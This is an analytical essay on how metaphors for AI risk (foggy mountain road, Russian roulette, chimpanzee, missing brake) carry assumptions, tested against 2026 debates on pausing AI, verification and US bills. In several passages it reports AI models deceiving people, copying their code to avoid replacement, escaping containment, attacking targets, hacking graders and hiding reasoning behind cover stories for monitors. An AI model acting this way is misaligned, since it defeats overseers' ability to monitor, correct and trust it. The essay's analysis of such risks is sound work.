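# What the main metaphors for AI risk assume: driving, arms race, roulette, cliff and genie

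## What a metaphor claims about a risk

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm through misuse, malfunction, or misalignment, which means that a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. The most serious harm would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Nobody has lived through one, so people who argue about the danger compare it to more familiar things. They describe AI development as a car without brakes, an arms race, Russian roulette, or a drive towards a cliff edge, and they describe the AI itself as a genie.

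Scholars, like columnists, make unstated assumptions when they write about AI risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for such assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, paying particular attention to metaphors, analogies and exaggeration. They found bold claims that often lacked support, and many descriptions of AI in human terms. They are critics of this literature, and they ran their search in September 2024, so their conclusions cannot reflect anything AI systems have done since. Looking for assumptions is still useful, because a comparison brings them with it even when the fear behind it is sound. For example, comparing AI development to a car assumes that it has a driver.

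### Source and target

Here, "metaphor" also covers similes and analogies. Linguists distinguish the three, but the distinction matters little for risk, since all of them describe one thing as another and carry assumptions from one to the other. *Metaphors we live by* (Lakoff and Johnson, 2003; first published in 1980) gave the account that most later work builds on, in which a metaphor lets people understand one kind of thing through another. The familiar thing is called the source, and the thing it describes is called the target.

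English speakers talk about time as if it were money. They spend it, waste it, budget it and invest it in other people. Money is the source and time the target, and the match is good enough that employers pay by the hour. The metaphor brings out how scarce time is, but it hides the fact that nobody can give time back the way a borrower returns money. As Lakoff and Johnson remark, "there are no time banks". A person who reasoned about time strictly as money would expect refunds. That expectation is a structural assumption, which is an unstated claim about how the target works that comes in with the metaphor.

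Lakoff and Johnson also make the much bigger claim that human thought is itself largely metaphorical, which they support mainly with examples of how people talk. Stone's *Narrative Frames* (2026) collects objections to the catalogue of metaphors that grew out of their work. Some critics say the catalogue relies on intuition and needs testing, and others say it leans towards Western, English-speaking cultures. None of this undermines the modest point that a metaphor highlights some features of its target and hides others. Stone's AI example is the word "race", which draws attention to speed and away from safety. He also cites experiments in which metaphors influenced people's reasoning.

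The psychologist Dedre Gentner explained in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) which features people carry over from source to target. They match objects in the source with objects in the target, then try to carry over the relations between objects, such as "the planet revolves around the sun". They leave behind attributes of single objects, such as "the sun is yellow". They can't carry over every relation, so they prefer those that a higher-order relation, such as cause, ties into a connected system. Gentner calls this preference the systematicity principle. When a teacher compares the atom to the solar system, students keep "more massive than", because mass, attraction and orbit constrain one another. They drop "hotter than", which also relates two objects but isn't part of that system.

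People who hear AI development described as a car carry over roughly the idea that the driver pressing the brake makes the car slow down, not the idea that it has four wheels. This brings with it the assumption that AI development has a driver and a brake, where "brake" means any working way to slow or stop either AI development or a system already in use. Causal relations are among those that listeners carry over most readily, and claims about risk consist largely of causal relations. So the parts of a metaphor that matter most for policy are also parts that listeners easily accept without noticing.

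Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, says that the listener then fills gaps in their picture of the target with relations from the source that fit the shared system. Each relation carried over this way is a candidate inference. It may be false, so the listener still has to check it against the facts of the target. People who know little about AI have many such gaps.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) reports one such check in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*. He thinks human learning is a better metaphor than statistical learning for deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. The metaphor suggests that models, like pupils, should gain a great deal from a planned curriculum, but when Barak wrote, he had not yet seen a convincing demonstration that they do. He kept the metaphor but gave up the idea that every intuition about pupils transfers to models. He advises saying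 that "this aspect of AI is like X" and distrusting any article whose message is that AI as a whole is like X.

### Four questions

Four structural assumptions in metaphors for AI risk have the most influence on what a person will want done. A speaker may make any of them without having considered whether it is true.

1. Who controls the system? "System" can mean a single AI model or the whole enterprise of building such models. The one in control may be a developer, a government, a crowd of rivals, the AI, or nobody.
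2. Can anyone stop it? A brake has to exist, somebody has to be able to reach it, and it has to work in time.
3. Can anyone undo the outcome? A company can withdraw a faulty product. Nobody can reverse an extinction.
4. Does harm come all at once? Discrete harm arrives in one identifiable event. Accumulative harm builds up through many smaller events, none of them decisive.

How sudden a harm is and whether it can be reversed are separate questions. A power cut is sudden but reversible, while the death of a language is slow and usually final. A metaphor can combine the two, so a listener who accepts that a harm would be sudden, like a fall, has probably also accepted that it would be final.

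### Bengio's mountain road

A paragraph by Yoshua Bengio shows how much can depend on this bundling. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel prize. In *Introducing LawZero* (2025), he announced a non-profit for AI safety research and described the analogy that had been motivating him. A driver takes loved ones up a newly built mountain road in thick fog, without signs or guardrails. They may be the first to come this way, and there is "an incredible prize at the top". They can see steep drops through gaps in the fog. Taking a turn too quickly could put the car in a ditch or, at worst, over a cliff. Bengio then moves from the car to companies and countries, whose competition pushes them to accelerate, and ends the paragraph with the children "with whose future we are currently playing Russian Roulette".

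Bengio was already using the road metaphor before 2025. Lowey (2024), in *AI development is like speeding in a car*, heard him use it at a conference in Montreal, and Bengio (2025) opened an essay in TIME with it, a year before he had new material from AI agents. In Montreal, he said there "might be a precipice behind that fog" and that the scientific evidence could not settle whether there was. In the LawZero post the drops are visible, so the doubt has moved from whether a cliff exists to whether this car will go over it. Bengio may have had grounds for the change, since the post lists new experiments in which AI models deceived people or tried to avoid replacement. But the later version, read alone, treats the cliff's existence as given.

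The driving and Russian roulette metaphors imply conflicting ways to reduce the risk. A driver in fog can slow down, and even slowing down a little helps, because at half the speed a car needs roughly a quarter of the distance to brake. Pulling the trigger slowly in Russian roulette doesn't reduce the danger, so the only safe move is not to pull it. The driving metaphor therefore supports speed limits, better headlights and guardrails, while the roulette metaphor supports ending the game. Bengio's own proposal fits the driving metaphor. He wants to build what he calls a Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own that estimates how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm, so that a guardrail can reject the dangerous ones. He took a similar position in September 2026, when he called for guardrails comparable to nuclear arms controls, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing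 control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

The metaphors also differ in who is in control. At first, "you" are driving. Once competition is added, there are many drivers, each with a reason to keep accelerating whatever the others prefer. TIME's *HOW TO MAKE AI SAFE* (2025), the print version of the essay, puts everyone in one car, where some passengers urge the rest to "slam down the gas pedal". In the roulette metaphor, adults are playing with the gun pointed at a child's head. These are different political problems. A dispute inside one car calls for a decision, rival cars call for an agreement, and gambling with someone else's life calls for a prohibition. None of these metaphors includes a vehicle with goals of its own. A car can skid but does not resist the brake, whereas Bengio worries elsewhere in the post about an AI model's apparent drive to preserve itself.

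In the driving metaphor, a tow truck can pull the car out of a ditch, but going over the cliff is final. A loaded chamber is also final, and Russian roulette has no equivalent of the ditch, a survivable accident from which the players might learn. Every harm in the paragraph about the mountain drive is a single event. The post also names algorithmic bias among the dangers that LawZero should help to reduce, but the driving metaphor leaves out this kind of harm, which happens one loan or job application at a time.

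Sans, in *From Scientist AI to AGI Mythology*, objects that Bengio never explains who built the car or why it is moving. The second objection is too harsh, since Bengio attributes the car's speed to competition. The first has some merit, because a driver who finds a car and a road ready-made bears less responsibility than a company that designed both and sold tickets.

### Explaining, evoking, counting

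Bengio writes that this is what AI development "feels like", so it would be unfair to read his paragraph as a proof. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) says that using a comparison to explain an unfamiliar idea or evoke a picture is harmless so long as nobody takes it for evidence. A speaker can also offer a comparison as evidence, by presenting it as a member of a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate (the frequency of some outcome among those cases). Barnett argues that the speaker then has to look for all the relevant cases, including those that weaken the argument.

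The post *analogy bank for ai safety*, which invites readers to submit and criticise comparisons, sets the same requirement. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's parody of a sceptical argument that breaks it: calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over the world, so superhuman AI is no cause for worry. The reference class in that argument is a single case, chosen for how it turned out. An argument that cites only nuclear weapons has the same defect.

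Bengio's metaphor of a foggy road conveys danger but can't supply a base rate, because in his description the driver may be the first to take the road. Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, has a known probability of one in six. Switching from the road to Russian roulette therefore replaces an unknown probability with a familiar one, and nothing in the paragraph containing both metaphors justifies the change.

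### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

Barnett's larger complaint is that people mistake comparisons for arguments, often because the speaker wants them to. He says listeners come away believing they have a specific, credible model of how future AI will behave when no such model exists, and that speakers choose comparisons for the feelings they produce. His main example is a podcast in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee or lion cub, which may be charming when young but maul its keeper as an adult, however carefully it was raised. Barnett asks why the animal should be a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. He grants that the comparison shows it is logically possible for an AI to behave well early on and badly later, but says it doesn't show that this is likely. He makes the same point about human evolution, which people often cite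 to argue that a trained system can end up with goals its training never aimed at. One could equally compare AI training to what a single person learns in a lifetime, which would be less alarming.

The retriever comparison isn't neutral either. People have domesticated very few species, and dogs took thousands of years. But developers do select AI models for good conduct, which looks more like breeding than adopting a wild animal. Barnett wants people to rely much less on animal metaphors, rather than swap one animal for the other, and to argue from concrete evidence and explicit models.

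In a reply to Barnett's post, David Manheim doubted that forecasters can avoid analogy. He argued that the AI systems in dispute do not exist yet, that nobody has a working theory of them, and that Barnett's own forecast, which Barnett calls a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", depends on unexamined intuitions about straight lines. Manheim called this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". He has a point, since Barnett describes future AIs as "born directly into our society" to fill "human-shaped holes", and both phrases are metaphors. But even if forecasters cannot avoid analogy, they can still say which analogy they are using and what would count against it, which is most of what Barnett asks for.

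Another reader, RobertM, defended analogies as a fast way to find out where two people's models differ. The podcast supports his point. Cotra and her host, Rob Wiblin, supposed that people who aren't worried about AI picture it as a designed tool, like Google Maps. Cotra then said the real difference, in her view, is that programmers wrote the code that determines what Google Maps does, and nobody writes an AI system that way. Comparing two metaphors had led her to a literal claim about how developers make AI.

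Chris Leong proposed that people deliberately pair an analogy with a plausible rival and explain where between the two AI falls. He thought the podcast had come close to this. Barnett disagreed, because serious optimists such as Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Robin Hanson do not think of AI as Google Maps, and an analogy looks better than it is when paired with a rival that opponents would reject. Both can be right, since pairing is a sound rule as long as the other side chooses the rival.

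### Writing out the premises

All parties to this exchange could accept a procedure that keeps the metaphor and takes away its immunity. *analogy bank for ai safety* sets out the bare form of an argument by analogy, where A is the target, B the source, C the conclusion, and ~ stands for "sufficiently similar in the relevant ways":

B ⇒ C
A ~ B
therefore A ⇒ C

In the post's example, someone argues that because governments regulate cigarettes, which may do more harm than good, they should also regulate AI, which may do the same. An opponent can deny that governments are right to regulate cigarettes, but will more often attack the similarity by pointing out that cigarettes are addictive or that tobacco companies lied to the public. The defender then has to say which similarity matters, perhaps that both products impose risks that people cannot meaningfully consent to. After that, the argument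 no longer needs the comparison, because it rests on a stated property of AI that anyone can look for evidence of.

To test a metaphor for AI risk, then, one rewrites it as numbered premises, with at least one for each of the four questions it answers, and asks of every premise what evidence bears on it. Evidence about the source does not count unless the similarity has support of its own. Cotra's chimpanzee, which chiefly concerns the question of control, comes out like this:

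1. Raising a chimpanzee changes how it behaves when young and leaves its adult drives much as they were.
2. Training does the same to an AI model: it changes how the model behaves in training and does not settle what the model will pursue later.
3. An adult chimpanzee can overpower its keeper, and a sufficiently capable AI could overpower its developers.
4. So a well-trained AI may one day turn on its developers.

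Zoologists could settle premise 1 without telling us anything about AI. The AI half of premise 3 is a forecast about capability, and people who disagree about the chimpanzee comparison may agree on it. The dispute is over premise 2, and some of the evidence on it doesn't involve animals. Bengio's LawZero post cites a model that hacked the computer when it was about to lose at chess, and another that covertly copied its own code into the system where its replacement would run. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026) reports that AI agents from leading companies had broken out of containment, launched cyberattacks against instructions and altered their answers to hide that they had cheated. Training plainly failed to secure obedience in those cases, but they don't show whether better training would secure it, or whether the failures grow or shrink as models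 become more capable. Rewriting a golden retriever metaphor as premises in the same way gives the opposite answer on premise 2, because breeding changes the dog's drives themselves. The two metaphors differ on whether training can do that to a machine.

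## Driving: who steers, and is there a brake?

The driving metaphor, written out in the same way, has more premises than the chimpanzee, and speakers leave most of them unspoken:

1. AI development is one vehicle, moving at one speed.
2. Somebody is driving it.
3. The controls work, so the wheel changes the car's direction and the brake reduces its speed.
4. The driver can see far enough ahead to react in time.
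5. Stopping is safe.
6. So the driver should turn or slow down when danger comes into view.

People who use the driving metaphor as a warning usually deny one of these premises and keep the rest. Bengio describes fog that keeps the driver from seeing the road. Others describe a car with a missing control, but disagree about whether it is the steering wheel or the brake.

### The wheel and the pedals

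Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on AI, took the driving metaphor from people he disagrees with. In April 2026 he told a conference in Geneva that huge investments were going into convincing the public that regulation just slows progress. He said opponents of regulation call unregulated AI the accelerator and regulation the brake. "They want a very fast car with no steering wheel," he replied, according to Digital Journal's *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026). Okic's *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer* quotes him as saying that a car with no brake is in trouble on a hill, but a car with no steering wheel is in even more trouble. Its headline refers to brakes, although Hinton was trying to replace that image.

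In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told BBC Newsnight that his industry had a "gas pedal" but no "brake pedal", in an interview that MyJoyOnline republished. On CNN, Quartz reported, he spoke of looking down at "the car we're driving" and finding only a gas pedal. The two wordings differ on who is responsible, because in the CNN version "we" are already driving without a brake, and "we" presumably includes Clark's own company.

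Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposes making the steering wheel more responsive rather than pressing either pedal. In a talk transcribed on SayIt, Tang says people took almost ten years to respond to the harm AI had caused. Steering here means quickly gathering diverse opinions when people see a potential harm, looking for "uncommon ground" (approaches that everyone can accept despite their differences) and putting those approaches into effect fast.

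If regulation is a brake, it affects only speed. People who expect AI to turn out well will want as little of it as possible, people who expect a disaster will want as much as possible, and they can only negotiate over the amount. This metaphor suits moratoriums, waiting periods and caps on computing power. If regulation is a steering wheel, it can change what developers build without necessarily slowing them down. That suits rules on safeguards, liability and permitted uses, or devoting more research to safety, whose share of work on AI Hinton put at "maybe one percent". Enthusiasts for rapid progress can accept steering without giving up speed, so the steering metaphor is a good reply to people who call regulation a brake.

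The driving metaphor also makes regulation seem to cause less delay than it does. A rule that developers must test a model before releasing it steers development if the results lead them to change the model, but it also acts as a brake by delaying the release. In a real car, steering also depends on speed. The tightest bend a car can hold has a radius of about v²/a, where v is its speed and a is the sideways acceleration its tyres can provide, so doubling the speed quadruples the radius. A driver going too fast for a bend can't steer around it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants both controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that developers need to "not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down".

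### Stopping distance

How fast is too fast depends on how far the driver can see. A car covers some distance before the driver reacts and some more while it brakes:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here d is the stopping distance, v the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road, a driver who can see 50 metres ahead can stop in time only if 1.5v + v²/14 is no more than 50. The top safe speed is therefore about 18 metres per second, or 65 km/h. At that speed the car travels 27 of the 50 metres before the driver touches the brake. If the driver takes three seconds to react instead of 1.5, the safe speed falls to about 46 km/h, with the same brakes and fog.

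The equation helps explain a dispute between Amodei and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He says that Amodei proposes slowing to something like 50 km/h, but that the driver needs to stop. With the figures above, a car needs about 82 metres to stop from 90 km/h and about 35 metres from 50 km/h. If the driver can see 50 metres, Amodei's advice is good. But in Häggström's fog you can hardly see your own hand, and with one metre of visibility the safe speed is about 2 km/h, which is almost a stop. The two men may therefore agree about driving and disagree only about how much warning AI developers will get.

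Most proposals in this debate would change one term of the equation. Tang's quicker wheel would shorten t, and adding Clark's missing pedal would raise a. Amodei wants to lower v. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, which ought to let people see farther down the road.

The pace of AI progress gives a rough illustration, not a forecast, of why reaction time matters for AI as it does for a driver who has to stop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with his colleague Marina Favaro in June 2026, reports that the length of task AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, faster than the earlier trend of every seven months. The figures come from METR, which tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and scores a model by the length at which it succeeds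 half the time. Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later.

Now suppose a warning sign appears and the response takes 18 months. At one doubling every four months, that delay spans 4.5 doublings:

2^(18/4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23

Models that could do 12 hours of work when the warning came would be doing about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by the time the response took effect 18 months later. At the older doubling time of seven months, the same delay would mean a sixfold increase. The delay is based on the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the strongest AI bill before the US Congress. They report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and Congress would have to pass it first.

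The illustration is harsher than the driving equation in one respect, because a car keeps a steady speed while its driver reacts, whereas these models keep improving. It could also mislead, because a model that can do tasks 23 times as long isn't 23 times as dangerous, and the trend can't be extended indefinitely. Tang's ten years would contain 30 doublings, a billionfold increase, which nobody should believe. Anthropic accepts that its curves might flatten, perhaps because good research judgement doesn't come from scaling up, or because chips and electricity run short. It said in June that it had not yet seen them flatten. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

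A driver also needs to see the road, and researchers' view of AI models is limited. METR found that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. There are also signs that models become harder to monitor as they improve. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some described advanced internal models that hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. For years, researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it breaking rules.

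Amodei argues that the view also improves as the car moves forward. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone significantly, so researchers could not have used the time to study those failures. He compares it to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models, he says, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. If he is right, the time to slow down is once researchers have such failures to study, which may be quite late. In September he worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. A law passed in December 2026 with an 18-month delay would come into force in June 2028, after that period had ended.

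### Is anyone driving?

AI development is more like many cars than one, and the number depends on which developers one counts. The acting head of UN Trade and Development, whom Okic quotes, warned that only a few economies and firms have the capacity to build and shape AI. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) counts thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source communities also advancing the technology, and concludes that no pause could cover them all. Both descriptions are accurate, because a few companies build frontier models, the most capable at any given time, while many others work some way behind them. An agreement among the leading companies would need few signatures but wouldn't stop the others, and one that covered everybody would be close to impossible to enforce.

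Clark wants people to keep control of AI through government policy, which would put governments in the driving seat. For much of 2026 the US government seemed content to let others drive. An executive order in June left safety testing voluntary. In September President Trump gathered the heads of AI companies at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

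Inside the companies, AI now does much of what a driver does. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The 80% figure doesn't show who makes the decisions, but Anthropic says that people supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method.

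One of its experiments shows the division of labour. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment, much as a passenger names the destination and lets the taxi driver choose the route. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

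Anthropic also tested whether Claude could steer research better than its researchers. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models only what had happened up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged the answers. Mythos Preview beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

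Sceptics say all this falls far short of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own more capable successor. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Fudan University cites, argues that Anthropic's main evidence is of faster programming tools under human oversight. The sceptics are right that the share of code Claude writes cannot by itself show that people have stopped steering. But Anthropic describes a narrowing role for them. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at the company, which now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes. If people set the goals while Claude writes the code and checks much of it, "someone is driving" remains true, but the driver handles fewer of the controls each year.

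Steering also fails at the level of individual models. Amodei's September essay describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The targets included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But the cars in Clark's, Hinton's and Bengio's metaphors have no goals of their own, so a missing pedal or steering wheel can't explain what the agents did.

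### What a brake would need

Clark did not tell the BBC how to build a brake pedal for AI, but *When AI builds itself* lists what a meaningful pause would require. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

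Verification is the hardest part. Anthropic distinguishes it from detection, a lower standard, and considers even detection much harder for AI than for other technologies. Developers can hide a training run far more easily than an army can hide a missile silo. The inputs are general-purpose, so no one can tell from a building full of chips what its owner is doing with them. A developer that carried on in secret could also take the lead. The post cites as a precedent the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a whole class of missiles. Anthropic observes that such regimes took decades to build and says "we don't have that long."

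Fudan University finds further obstacles to a pause. In June 2026 there was no agreed standard for verifying one and no independent body to do it. Some of the work was also becoming secret, since eight technology firms had agreed in May to put their AI on the US military's classified networks. Models also change within weeks or months, so several generations might be released and replaced while diplomats negotiated over the first.

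A single company can pause whenever it likes, but Anthropic says this would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause, because it would change who the front-runner is without creating the wider deliberation that it thinks the world lacks. In the driving metaphor, each car already has its own brake. The missing brake would have to slow several cars at once and let each driver see that the others were slowing, so in practice it would be a treaty.

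Anthropic used to promise a brake of its own, but in February 2026 it withdrew its commitments to pause unilaterally. Quartz describes the decision as a retreat from a pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous, and says the company blamed a regulatory climate that had come to favour national competitiveness over precaution. In June the company said it expected to slow down or pause if a working verification system existed and the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that it could build AI safely. That promise is weaker than the one it withdrew, because Anthropic itself would decide whether the condition had been met.

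Amodei's September plan addresses part of the verification problem. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access, so that they can check training as well as finished models and report incidents. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. They can tell the public whether Anthropic has slowed down, but they can't check a rival that hasn't given them access.

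### Brakes people have used

Companies do hold models back. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Mythos Preview to the public because it was too good at finding flaws in software, and gave access to about 40 organisations, later about 150. Mills reports that by November Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

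But a model that stays inside the company can still do damage and help to build its successor. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told her. Withholding a model puts a brake on public use, but it may do little to slow development unless the company also restricts what its own staff do with the model.

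Anthropic has started to do that, on a small scale. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company also delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These are real brakes, since they slow development itself, and Anthropic applied them without waiting for anyone else. But they are light, since task lengths double every four months and 14 days is only about a ninth of that time.

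Häggström assumed, generously in his view, that six more generations of Claude would pass before Anthropic lost the ability to stop its own AI. A 14-day wait for each adds up to 84 days, so he concluded that he should have described Amodei as slowing from 90 km/h to 85, not to 50. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. That would be between half and three-quarters of a doubling. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait until his competitors have to.

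The US government has used a brake too. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew them from all customers. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). So American officials can already get a model off the market quickly. But the order was an export control on who could use the models, and it did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones.

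A general power to stop AI models would need a new law. In September Senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch" and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on either. By early December Congress had three more detailed proposals, none of them yet law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, with power to block dangerous models. They differ in where they would put the brake:

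- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

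Only the SAFE AI Act would both cover the models that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping to themselves and set something like a speed limit. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect allow the government to ban fully automated AI research. Their main complaint is its 18-month delay, although the Commerce Secretary could use an emergency brake, in the form of halting orders, almost immediately.

### Critics of the brake pedal

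Many people doubted that Clark wanted a brake. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, filed confidentially for a share offering on 1 June, and published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June. Five days later it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University points out that the post's figures are both a warning to the public about self-improving AI and evidence for investors of how far ahead Anthropic is. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, accused the company of seeking government intervention to protect its position. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he did not think the post was "a genuine call to slow down". The magazine asked Anthropic how its brake would work and got no reply. Clark told the BBC that he simply wanted to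 tell the world what people inside AI companies were seeing.

The timing is a fair reason to doubt the motive, but it isn't evidence of whether the car has a brake. Clark thinks someone could build the missing brake, whereas Giansiracusa calls a slowdown "literally impossible", with "zero chance" of happening. Giansiracusa therefore accepts the frightening half of the metaphor. He still expects AI to keep progressing without cause for concern, because he rejects the idea that there is a hazard on the road.

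Later events are mixed evidence of sincerity. Amodei repeated his call for slower progress when Anthropic went public, by which time the company no longer needed publicity for the offering. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that heads of other large AI companies joined him in September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", but Mills quotes him praising his own chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. But the brakes that Anthropic has applied have done it little harm so far. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the 14-day wait and the other November proposals.

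The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a more practical objection in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced. He argued that if a company has the best model and says it wants a slowdown, it should bar itself from using that model to work on frontier AI and let everyone else use it. By definition, he said, the frontier would then not advance, and the leader would not pull further ahead. Anthropic was doing the opposite. Howard was testing whether Anthropic meant what it said; he does not want a slowdown himself and would rather open the technology up to as many people as possible.

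His rule wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing, whatever the definition. A rival could use the best model to build a better one, and the restriction would then pass to that rival. The leader could also keep improving its models with human researchers and older AI. But the rule would prevent a company from using its lead to extend it, and one firm could adopt the rule without a treaty or inspectors. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted five months later is a short version of the same restriction, without Howard's condition that everyone else should have the model in the meantime.

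### Stopping in traffic

Drivers learn not to stop in the middle of a motorway, and the case against pausing AI is similar. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up". If rivals would keep going, as the arms race metaphor assumes, a careful company that stops gives up its influence over how they build AI.

Amodei says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On this view, even a safe stop would harm people, because some would die before a delayed cure arrived. The driving metaphor leaves out this harm, since a motorist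 who pulls over usually loses only time. An ambulance would be a better comparison because delay can kill the patient, although its driver still has to slow down when visibility is poor.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees with Amodei about how long the slowdown has to be. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on making AI safe. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. That is much longer than the United States' lead over China, so he expects that American companies can't do it alone. Whether a domestic slowdown could be enough depends on how long the safety work takes and how long the leader can slow down before someone else overtakes it, and nobody has measured either well. If the work takes longer than the lead allows, a slowdown needs China's agreement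 or else gives up the lead with the work unfinished.

Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about slowing down, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do.

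A pause can also make AI development faster once it ends. Häggström's calculation assumed that no "technological overhang" would build up during each 14-day wait, meaning that developers would not accumulate anything that let them catch up quickly afterwards. If chips and research ideas build up while training is paused, the car could go faster after the stop than it did before. The size of this effect depends on what the pause covers. A rule that stops only the training of new models lets chipmakers and researchers keep working, while the SAFE AI Act would permit limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could restrict some of this buildup.

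## The arms race: rivals, a finish line and a prize

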